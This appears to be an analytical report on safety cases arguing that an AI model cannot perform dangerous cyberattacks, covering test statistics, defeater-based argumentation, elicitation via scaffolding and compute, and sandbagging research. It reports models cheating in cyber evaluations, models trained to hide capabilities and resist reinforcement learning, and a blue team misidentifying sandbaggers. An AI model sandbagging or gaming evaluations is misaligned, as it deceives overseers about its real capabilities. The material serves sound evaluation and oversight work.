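The test results are at the bottom of the argument. Independent reviewers should check that the tests were run and interpreted correctly. This includes looking for cheating in the transcripts, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The last side-claim is that the tests drew out everything the system can do. The template lists three reasons to doubt this: attackers may keep better techniques to themselves, they may have better training data, and a sudden jump in capability could let a model sandbag even through fine-tuning.

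### What 60 failures show

Suppose M attempts the trial intrusion 60 times and fails every time. Its chance of success on each attempt, p, may still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the probability of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. The conventional upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If M's success rate were higher than 4.9%, it would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of failing all 60 attempts. The developer can therefore rule out such rates with 95% confidence. The same result can't rule out a rate of 3% or 4% at that confidence level, although the true rate may well be zero.

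A bound of 4.9% is not very reassuring, because attackers can try again. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 63% in the 20 attempts that M's claim allows. An attacker with 50 independent attempts does better still:

1 − (1 − 0.049)^50 ≈ 92%

To hold this figure to 10%, the developer has to show that p is no more than about 0.21%. With the same 95% confidence, that takes 1,422 runs without a success. In general, if the attacker has k attempts and the developer will tolerate a probability r that at least one succeeds, the number of clean runs it needs is

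n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

The developer needs about 28 clean runs for each attempt the attacker can make if r = 10%, and about 298 if r = 1%. At 0.1%, which Clymer and colleagues gave as an example of an acceptable risk, the developer would need about 150,000 clean runs to cover 50 attempts.

Few developers could afford to run a 40-hour intrusion 1,422 times, so the money is probably better spent on easier tasks. If M also fails every task that takes a specialist an hour, its success rate on the 40-hour intrusion is probably far below 4.9%, provided that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for M.

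The calculation also treats every run as independent, which is unrealistic. The 60 runs might be ten on each of six practice networks, and M may fail all ten runs on one network for a single reason, such as unfamiliar software. In the extreme case, M either always succeeds or always fails on a given network. The developer then has only six observations, and its upper bound on the share of networks that M can break into is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. More runs on the same six networks would not lower that figure. AISI accounts for this by resampling tasks and runs separately when it calculates its margins of error. Its estimates for long tasks depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

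Dependence between attempts also works against the attacker. If M always fails on a particular company's network, repeated attempts there won't help. An attacker willing to rob any company can get around this by switching to another.

The bound of 39% also assumes that the six networks are a random sample of the networks that attackers will target. But a developer tests on networks that it can build, score and run safely, while an attacker looks for companies with poor defences. More runs would make the developer surer about networks like the ones it tested, but would not establish the side-claim about proxy tasks, which is that real targets are like those networks.

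### Where the strongest models stood in late 2026

Clymer and colleagues rated tests for dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence, but only for weaker systems. They reasoned that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

In cybersecurity, the strongest models are well past the template's threshold. The template's example requires that the system not raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 grades cyber tasks by almost the same tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. By spring 2026, leading models were passing most of AISI's expert-level tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

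These models can now complete long tasks too. Mythos Preview succeeded on every run of the six longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrow exercises. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed a cap on how much text the model could read and write. The longest task would take an expert about 12 hours, so the suite can't show where these models would begin to fail or directly test M's 40-hour threshold.

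AISI usually reports such results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, this was 16 minutes. The figure is useful for tracking progress, but a developer should not treat it as the limit of what the model can do, since the model may sometimes complete much longer tasks.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to link many steps into one attack. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI notes that the networks were small and undefended and that the model started with access to them, so the results don't show how it would do against a real, defended company. But anyone who argues that a comparable model can't attack such a company now has to rely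 on the defences or the difficulty of getting in, and would need to test those.

Newer models are stronger still. In September 2026, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" on OpenAI's own scale. Developers can therefore no longer make a general inability argument about cyberattacks for the leading models. The argument may still work for a small model like M, but the developer would have to test whether the model lacks the capability. Open-weight models are not far behind the leading ones. In July 2026, AISI found that two of the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them.

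Biology is less clear-cut. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. The September 2026 results for Mythos 5.1 on the automated tests for CB-1 were:

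| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Level that Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.81 | above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.87 | above 0.80 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.58 | 0.221, the expert average |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | all criteria met for 1 of 10 pathogens | all criteria met for 10 of 10 with at least one method |

The model fell well short only on the last test. Anthropic doubts that this test is a meaningful proxy, because a design can score well on it and still not work biologically. The company says it is difficult to be fully confident that the model crosses CB-1, but it treats the model as though it does and relies on safeguards.

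The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it, because the model has few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. This is still an inability claim, and it depends heavily on human opinion. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2. Of three chemists, two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0.

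One exercise counts somewhat against the claim. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to make crops resistant to a hypothetical engineered fungus. The two teams that included specialists in plant disease did slightly better on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from that of the generalists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, and here the model seems to have replaced much of it. Still, five teams are a small sample, and a specialist in plant disease is not necessarily one of the world's leading experts.

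In June 2026 Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 fell below the CB-2 threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 fell below the threshold too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence from that model's system card. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders thought that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but says Anthropic should state what higher number would have changed it. The objection is serious because without such a number reviewers can't say in advance which result would prove the claim false.

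## Listing and answering the reasons the argument might fail

In eliminative argumentation, an author first decides what would prove a claim false. The author states the claim, lists the reasons to doubt it, answers each one with evidence or a further argument, and records the doubts that remain. Confidence in the claim comes only from removing doubts. Goodenough and colleagues, the engineers who brought rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters into safety cases, set out the idea in 2012.

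Starting from doubts is meant to counter confirmation bias. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, give the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The investigation found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. A developer whose model has failed every test so far could easily make the same mistake.

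### Counting the doubts

In 2013 Goodenough and colleagues worked through a small case claiming that the key markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The claim would fail if experts reviewing the design found an ambiguity, or if users made errors because they misread a key. The engineers answer with a review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors.

Each answer raises further doubts. The reviewers may have looked at an old design, or done the review badly. The logs may be inaccurate. Even accurate logs are weak evidence if there were too few trials, the users were atypical, or the conditions of use were atypical. These six specific doubts replace the two general ones, because answering the six also answers the two. The engineers treat four as answered. They don't yet have evidence that the users and conditions were typical, so confidence in the claim is 4|6,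 which they read as "four out of six".

An author could keep raising doubts about the answers forever, but the engineers stop when they think no further doubt would be credible. For example, they take it as given that the review followed accepted practice.

The score comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who extended Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal to establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. If someone has identified n reasons for doubt and eliminated i of them, Cohen calls i|n the Baconian probability of the hypothesis. His scale runs from no doubts eliminated to all identified doubts eliminated, rather than from impossible to certain as ordinary probability does. A score of 0|6 for the keypad would mean only that nobody has checked the markings, not that they are confusing. The score cannot be simplified like a fraction, because 2|4 leaves two doubts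 open and 1|2 leaves one.

The 2012 report compares the two scales using a program made of four blocks of code. Each block has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error so bad that every run of the block fails. Before any testing, the probability that the program has no such error is 0.999^4, or about 99.6%. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises this probability to 99.9%, which looks like a small gain, while Cohen's score goes from 0|4 to 3|4.

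Goodenough and colleagues prefer the score because it shows what the test achieved. But anyone deciding whether to use the program would also want to know about the 99.6%. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people want to know how likely a top claim is to be true, and they suggest putting the probability into the claim itself, such as "the system is safe with 99.99% probability". The author can then list the reasons to doubt that claim.

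The same approach works for M. If the developer claims that M's success rate is at most 0.21%, one doubt is that the developer has run too few attempts to know, and 1,422 clean runs would remove that doubt. Another thousand clean runs would lower the statistical bound but would not change the score on Cohen's scale. This is useful because the developer can then raise the score only by answering a different doubt, such as whether the practice networks resemble real ones.

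### What the count leaves out

A developer who thinks of only one doubt about M and answers it scores 1|1, which the engineers would call total confidence. A developer who lists ten doubts and answers eight scores only 8|10, but probably knows far more about the model.

The engineers compare a list of doubts to a hazard analysis, which is also unlikely to find everything. A full score means only that no identified doubt remains. In their 2013 paper, they say that most people find this disturbing at first. They reply that every safety case is open to revision, and that somebody always decides at some point that the search for problems has gone far enough. Eliminative argumentation lets reviewers see that decision.

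Diemert and colleagues go further and treat the possibility of an overlooked doubt as a defeater that needs its own answer. For a list of ways a component can fail, the answer might be that experienced people made the list using a systematic method. The author would report the little doubt that remained as a risk. This reply is reasonable, but it makes confidence depend on how good the search was, which the score doesn't measure.

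The score also treats every doubt as equal. In 2012 the engineers acknowledged that it should reflect how likely or important each doubt is, and left this to later work. They also showed that the score depends on how the author divides up the argument. Their four-block program has two possible paths. After the single test, an author who argues block by block gets 3|4 and one who argues path by path gets 1|2, though one doubt remains in both cases. They concluded that nobody should compare scores from different arguments, and in 2013 they added that the number of doubts remaining matters more than the total.

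Counting the doubts that remain open protects against padding. Suppose M's developer has six doubts and has settled only the one about scoring errors, for a score of 1|6. It could split that doubt into five smaller ones, settle them all, and report 5|10, but five doubts would still be open. However, the developer could also easily lower that count by merging the five open doubts into one, "M might do better in practice than in our tests", without changing anything about M. Reviewers therefore have to read the doubts and judge how serious each one is.

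By 2023 Goodenough and Weinstock, writing with Diemert and Joyce, had moved to a scale of unknown, low, moderate and high confidence. Whoever makes the argument writes down a rule for combining the evidence. In their example, code inspection and unit tests give moderate confidence that a sorting routine has no defects, and adding a formal proof gives high confidence. This is better than a count because a reviewer can dispute the rule. The rule for a sorting routine reflects widely accepted practice in software engineering, but nobody has comparable experience with claims that an AI model cannot do something, so M's developer would have to defend its own rule.

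There is little evidence on how well the method works in practice. The software company BlackBerry QNX used eliminative induction for the 2018 certification of its operating system, after preparing six earlier cases with other techniques. It reports that the method made its case "more honest". The company is judging its own work, but it can at least compare the method with alternatives it tried on the same product.

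### A positive argument with doubts attached

Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and colleagues helped develop, starts instead with a positive argument that the system is safe. The author builds this argument, and then the author and the reviewers attach defeaters to any part they doubt. The standard for accepting the result is indefeasible confidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, explain as confidence that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Authors can use this standard to decide when to stop, although applying it still takes judgement.

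Each claim in the argument is true, false or unsupported. A defeater's effect on a claim depends on the defeater's own status and on whether it is "exact", meaning the precise negation of that claim.

| Status of the defeater | Claim under an ordinary defeater | Claim under an exact defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| True | Unsupported | False |
| False | Same as if the defeater were absent | True |

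Suppose the argument about M contains the claim "M failed all 60 trial intrusions", and a reviewer attaches the defeater "the scoring program is faulty". The claim becomes unsupported, even though the reviewer has offered no evidence. If the developer then finds a fault, the claim stays unsupported rather than becoming false, because a faulty program may still have scored all 60 runs correctly.

If the developer thinks the program works, it has to show that the reviewer's defeater is false. It can attach an exact defeater, "the scoring program is not faulty", to the reviewer's defeater, and support it by staging some thefts and showing that the program detected them. The reviewer's defeater is then false, and the claim regains its earlier status. A weaker reply, such as "the reviewer has never seen the program", would only make the reviewer's defeater unsupported, which still leaves the claim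 unsupported.

Bloomfield and colleagues also point out that a false claim beneath a conclusion leaves the conclusion unsupported but does not show that it is false. For example, M might succeed at an exercise that the developer expected it to fail and still be unable to carry out the 40-hour intrusion.

Authors can also build an eliminative argument inside Assurance 2.0 by attaching an exact defeater near the top, such as "M can carry out the intrusion", and trying to refute every way it could be true. The two methods differ mainly in which kind of argument their inventors prefer.

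Eliminative argumentation is better at getting people to write down their doubts, and it gives each test a purpose, since a test that removes no doubt adds nothing to the score. But Assurance 2.0 shows more clearly how much an unresolved doubt weakens the case. A score of 5|6 sounds good even if the remaining doubt is that the developer tested the wrong model, which in Assurance 2.0 would leave the top claim unsupported. An Assurance 2.0 case is also easier to read, because the software can hide refuted doubts while keeping them for later reviewers who may share them.

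However, Assurance 2.0 lets an author mark a defeater as a residual doubt and justify accepting it, after which the software treats the defeater as false. The software can then report the top claim as true while doubts about it remain, so reviewers have to check the list of residual doubts as well as the result.

A positive argument also needs positive reasons, and these are scarce for AI systems. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that finding such reasons after the fact may not be feasible for machine-learning systems, which lack the structure and design that would provide them. The only positive reason in M's case is that M is weak, and the evidence for this is a series of failed tests. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that even ordinary safety cases are somewhat like this. An author who works through a list of hazards is in effect arguing that nobody knows of any circumstances in which the system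 is unsafe.

Combining the two methods seems best for M. The developer can draw the positive argument, so that readers see which step each doubt affects, and build the list of doubts as eliminative argumentation recommends. The developer should name the remaining doubts and leave out the score.

Indefeasible confidence is a very demanding standard for an inability claim. Better scaffolding is a credible development that could change the decision about M, and everyone expects it to arrive. An inability claim with no time limit could therefore never meet the standard, though one that covers only three months might.

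An example from Bloomfield and colleagues shows that even an argument about simple equipment must account for time. An electrician argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK. A reviewer objects that any of the three could work now and soon fail. Evidence that the bulb is an LED refutes the doubt that it will soon wear out, but the electrician has no such answer for the switch or the wiring. The top claim therefore stays unsupported until the argument covers the future as well as the present. The electrician can rely on what people know about how long LEDs last, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how long a model's incapacity will last.

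### Finding and recording defeaters

Both methods depend on somebody thinking of the right doubts and writing them down clearly. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording them. The team collected 46 papers on safety cases and related documentation, and two researchers independently coded their discussion of gaps and good practice. From this the team derived 16 criteria, such as recording who found a defeater, what assumptions it rests on, and what risk remains after the response to it. The form groups its fields under what, why, who, when, where and how.

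The team filled in cards for two very different systems. One is a drone that must detect and avoid other aircraft while flying out of its operator's sight. Its safety argument relied on the assumption that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify the errors they share, the proposed fix is not available on every drone, and some risk of missing an aircraft remains. The other system is a circuit made of DNA, a technology that might one day help deliver drugs to the right place in the body. The team has published twelve more cards from seven systems.

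While doing this, Gohar and colleagues found several published defeaters that were too vague to use because they amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." A form that requires a rationale and a trigger should help prevent this. The researchers' cards show that the form can hold the information, but they have not yet run a user study to test whether reviewers who use it find more problems. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which an author makes a case look robust by choosing which doubts to include. An author could fill in 50 cards about trivial doubts and leave out the serious one.

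The events and triggers field is the most useful one for an inability argument. It covers conditions that could activate a defeater later, including speculative ones such as an expected change in regulation. Gohar and colleagues say that current frameworks typically have no way to revisit such defeaters when conditions change.

AI models can help with the search. In a 2024 study, Viger and colleagues had GPT-4 generate defeaters for parts of two real safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reanalysed the results. It reports 75 defeaters for the car and 97 for CERN, but in one place gives the total as 171 rather than 172.

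Two reviewers rated each defeater's account of what the flaw was, where it was in the argument, and why it mattered. They gave each answer 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One of the CERN defeaters was that the argument relied entirely on a single system to detect dangerous losses from the particle beam. It scored 2 each for what and where, but 1 for why, because it just assumed that the detection system might fail.

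Rohlinger and colleagues measured how far the reviewers agreed using Cohen's kappa, named after a different Cohen:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases in which the reviewers agreed and p_e is the share in which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them used each rating. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. On why the cruise-control defeaters mattered, the reviewers agreed in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 57%, so kappa was slightly negative, at −0.024. The other five values ranged from 0.147 to 0.442.

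On that same question, one reviewer gave the top rating to 55 of the 75 defeaters and the other to 50, and each gave only one 0. But they disagreed about which ones were specific enough. This matters for anyone who plans to generate hundreds of defeaters and keep the good ones, because two qualified people may keep different ones.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the rating. It learned mostly from defeaters the reviewers agreed on, and the team tested it on 92 others, mostly ones the reviewers had disagreed on. Their headline result is an average F1 score of 0.84 when the program is compared with both reviewers together. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. Against one reviewer at a time, the version the team considered best overall scored between 0.43 and 0.69.

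That version also gave the top rating to almost everything, so it is of little use for choosing among defeaters. On what the flaw was, it gave the top rating to 36 of the 42 cruise-control defeaters in the test and 47 of the 50 from CERN. The team reports that the program agreed with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other, but this is weak evidence, since most of the test cases were chosen because the reviewers had disagreed about them.

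None of these ratings measures whether a defeater is true or whether a human reviewer would have missed it. GPT-4 is also an old model, and current models would probably write better defeaters. M's developer could reasonably use a current model to add to its list of defeaters, as long as people then decide which ones matter.

### Six doubts about M

For M, six doubts are enough to show how the sorting works. A real list would be longer, and outsiders should add to it, as the external reviewers did when they looked for defeaters in Google DeepMind's scheming case.

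| Doubt | Kind | What the developer does before release | Status at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring was wrong | Undermining | Stages thefts to test the scoring program, and has people read the transcripts | Settled |
| M was sandbagging | Undercutting | Fine-tunes M to succeed, and looks for unexpected jumps in its scores | Residual |
| The tests missed an easier route | Undercutting | Pays outside specialists to look for other routes | Residual |
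| Someone uses better scaffolding or more computation | Rebutting | Tests M with the best current scaffolding and with increasing amounts of computation | False today, may become true |
| Other people fine-tune M | Rebutting | Fine-tunes M itself up to the stated limit, and secures the weights | False today, may become true |
| M gets new tools or access | Undermining | Records exactly which tools M had in the tests | False today, may become true |

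Of the six reasons the argument might fail, a scoring error is the easiest to rule out, and the developer can do it now. The developer can put invented customer records with unique names into each practice network, copy them out in several ways, and check that the scoring program detects every copy. People can read all 60 transcripts for successes that the program missed. The developer should also have a professional penetration tester break into each network, because any model would look incapable if a setup mistake had made the network impossible to enter. Nothing that happens after release can change what M did in the runs, but someone may still discover a mistake in the checking. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) allows for this by letting an author "uneliminate" a defeater when new evidence counts against the claim.

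Reading transcripts cannot settle whether the model is sandbagging, because a deliberately poor attempt can look like an honest one. The evidence for inability is stronger if the model also fails much easier tasks and still fails after fine-tuning, but some doubt remains.

The argument might also fail if a real network has an easier route to the data than the practice networks do. Suppose all six practice networks require M to exploit a software flaw. On a real network, the customer records might also be in a forgotten backup among several million files. Finding it could take a person most of 40 hours, but M only a few minutes. Specialists can look for such routes and the developer can test the ones they find, but nobody can show that they have found them all.

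Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by risk, which is the likelihood of the problem multiplied by the harm it would do. A doubt is significant if its risk is above the threshold for concern, and the safety case's author then has to eliminate or reduce it, not just record it. Minor doubts are below the threshold individually but might exceed it together, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 might be acceptable, but not 100. Doubts are negligible if even many of the same kind would together stay below the threshold.

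They also give a rough upper limit on the probability that the claim is false:

P(claim false) ≤ P(gap in the reasoning) + P(faulty evidence) + P(a step that does not apply here)

Each term is the probability that residual doubts of that kind are justified. If reviewers put sandbagging at 1% and a missed route at 2%, and consider everything else negligible, the total is at most 3%. A developer might accept 3% when the harm is the theft of one company's customer records, but could not accept it for a catastrophe, where the limit might be 0.1%. Whether a doubt is significant therefore depends partly on how severe the harm would be. The calculation assumes that the list of residual doubts is complete, so, like Cohen's score, it cannot account for doubts that nobody thought of.

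**Some doubts are false today but may become true.** On the day of release, the developer may have good evidence that nobody has better scaffolding than it does, that nobody else can fine-tune M, and that M has only the tools it had in the tests. All of this could change within the three months the claim covers.

The claim allows an attacker six specialist-months of work on prompts and scaffolding, but sets no limit on how much computation M may use in each attempt. The amount of computation can determine whether a model succeeds, as it did for GPT-5.5 on one of AISI's longest tasks. The developer should state a limit and test M up to it.

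The developer can partly answer the doubt about fine-tuning now, by fine-tuning M with 1% of its training computation and testing the result. This answers the doubt for anyone with similar data and skill, and nobody else can use more computation while only the developer has the weights. If someone stole the weights, or the company started selling fine-tuning as a service, other people could use more than 1%. The claim might still be true as worded, but it would no longer be a good reason to think M safe.

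New tools would make the evidence out of date. A customer might connect M to a company's password manager, for example, or the developer might add a program that scans networks for known flaws.

Doubts of this kind are easy to lose track of once they are answered. With the scoring doubt and these three answered, M would score 4|6 at release, the same as the keypad. In Assurance 2.0 the three would be refuted defeaters, which stay in the case only as commentary. Both methods let an author record that a doubt has been answered without recording how long the answer will hold. Diemert and colleagues do plan for change by letting an author include evidence that is not yet available and raise or lower confidence when it arrives. They hope confidence will mostly rise as field data comes in, but with M it is more likely to fall, because the tests measured what people could do with the model in March.

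So the developer has to attach an expiry condition to each of these three doubts, meaning an observable event, measurement or date after which nobody may rely on the argument. The trigger field on a defeater card is a sensible place for it. For new tools, the condition can be an event the developer controls, such as a change to the list of tools. A theft of the weights is also an event, but the developer may not find out about it for months. Scaffolding improves gradually, and the developer will have to test M again to learn whether it has become good enough to defeat the argument.

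## When a failed test does not show inability

Testing M again is useful only if a failure on the new test is good evidence. A single success would refute the claim about M, but a failure shows less, because it depends on how the evaluators ran the test. On Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, what counts is M's best result across all background conditions:

capability = max over c of score(c) ≥ score(c₀)

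Here c is a way of running M, including the prompt, tools, scaffolding and computation, and c₀ is the way the evaluators chose. They see only score(c₀), which is a lower bound on what M can do unless M cheated. The template by Goemans and colleagues covers the whole gap between that score and what M can do with one side-claim, that the tests drew out everything the system can do.

That side-claim is false if the evaluators did too little to elicit the capability, or if the model held it back. Weak elicitation is the more common problem, and researchers have measured its effect.

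### How much better elicitation adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ways of improving a finished model, such as giving it tools, writing better prompts, or generating many answers and picking the best. It compared them by how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, so the 1% limit in the claim about M is about right for the techniques of that time.

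Scaffolding alone can nearly double a model's score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The best scaffolds often build in knowledge of the benchmark, for example with separate prompts for isolating the bug and for writing test cases, so some of this gain may not carry over to other work. But an attacker who only wants to break into networks can specialise a scaffold in the same way.

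Fine-tuning makes a large relative difference to small models. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters solved 7.7% of NYU CTF Bench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, at the first attempt. Qwen3-14B, an open model of the same size, solved 2.0% without that training. Both scores are low, but a developer who tested only the unmodified model would have measured about a quarter of the success rate that fine-tuning could reach.

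Attackers can also learn from their failures. On another set of capture-the-flag exercises, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that repeatedly refining the prompt could work better than repeating the same attempt. The earlier calculation from M's 60 failures doesn't account for this, because it gave the attacker the same chance of success, p, on every attempt. If the attacker improves the prompt each time, p rises, and the developer needs more clean runs than the formula gives.

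Some of the largest recent gains have come from letting a model work for longer. Evaluators usually set this limit in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the 80% time horizon of the strongest models on its narrow cyber tasks was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

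AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Evaluators who set a low limit to save money therefore miss attacks that almost anyone could afford.

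Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI estimates that the number needed grows in proportion to the time a person would take raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. Its 32-step simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on less than 30 million tokens. By that estimate, a 40-hour attack would need at least roughly 50 to 60 million, and AISI's general figure for a week of work is in the billions. If M's developer had stopped each trial intrusion at 10 million tokens, the 60 failures would be almost no evidence of inability.

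More computation does not help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow, summaries of their earlier work so that they could keep going, and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. The average gains over the usual budget were:

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain in points |
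|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet extra tokens added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Even within cybersecurity, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that more spending raised success on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag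 exercises, but did not meaningfully improve results on a benchmark of defensive work.

Feedback also makes repeated attempts more effective. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right. Network intruders often get such feedback automatically, because they can see whether an exploit worked.

Evaluators can plot success against the token budget to check whether they gave the model enough tokens. If the curve is still rising at the limit, they stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is more reassuring, unless it is flat at zero, as M's would be on the 40-hour intrusion. The tasks that models solved only after 10 million tokens also showed no success before that point. M's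 developer should therefore look for a plateau on easier tasks that M sometimes completes, and record how many steps of the long intrusion M completes at each budget.

### Models trained to hide a capability

Extra tokens and better scaffolding help little if the model isn't trying. To study this, researchers build models that sandbag. The models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the capability is there, then try to recover it without the password.

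Fine-tuning on a small number of high-quality demonstrations was often enough to elicit abilities that the model had not shown in testing, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow part of the subject. When evaluators had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably. Demonstrations give the model good attempts to learn from, but reinforcement learning strengthens the better attempts that the model makes by itself, so it is unlikely to work well if the model never makes a good one.

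Those researchers knew which models were locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators who had not been told could identify the models that sandbagged. A red team prepared five models, of which only two, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged on any task. The red team also gave some of the models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the evaluators.

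A blue team then spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one model out of five correctly. It accused all three honest models of sandbagging and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. One of the models it accused, Yew, was a small public model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had expected a model of Yew's size to be more capable, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

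With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the blue team got two out of five right. That score understates how well the training worked. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration brought out Cedar's full performance, and the researchers later confirmed that it would have worked on Oak, which the blue team had not had time to try. But demonstrations sometimes improved honest models too, by 10 points in one case, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

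A false alarm of this kind, where a demonstration raises an honest model's score, does little harm to an inability argument, because M's developer has to find out what M can do and can leave open why it did worse before. If one demonstration raises the score by 10 points, the original test understated the honest model's ability too. The false alarm does matter when the demonstration gives away the answer. In the tic-tac-toe game, most models learned to win from one example because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. The developer should therefore demonstrate an intrusion on one network and test M on others.

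Fine-tuning is the best available way to counter sandbagging, but it needs good demonstrations of the right task. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that lower-quality demonstrations produced only moderate gains in the 2024 password study. Demonstrations of a different task may not help. These demonstrations recovered much of Cedar's performance, because Cedar sandbagged on nearly everything, but almost none of Oak's, because Oak sandbagged only on capture-the-flag exercises. A general attempt to train away refusals recovered no performance from either model.

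M's developer can get demonstrations fairly easily. It already needs a professional penetration tester to break into each practice network to show that entry is possible, and it can record those sessions. Other developers will find demonstrations harder to get. Nobody can demonstrate an attack that is beyond every human specialist, and few evaluators would want to write out a correct demonstration of making a biological weapon.

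Without demonstrations, evaluators may have to rely on reinforcement learning. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement learning, and some kept their capability hidden throughout. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations quickly recovered the capability. Failure after reinforcement learning is therefore weaker evidence of inability than failure after fine-tuning on good demonstrations.

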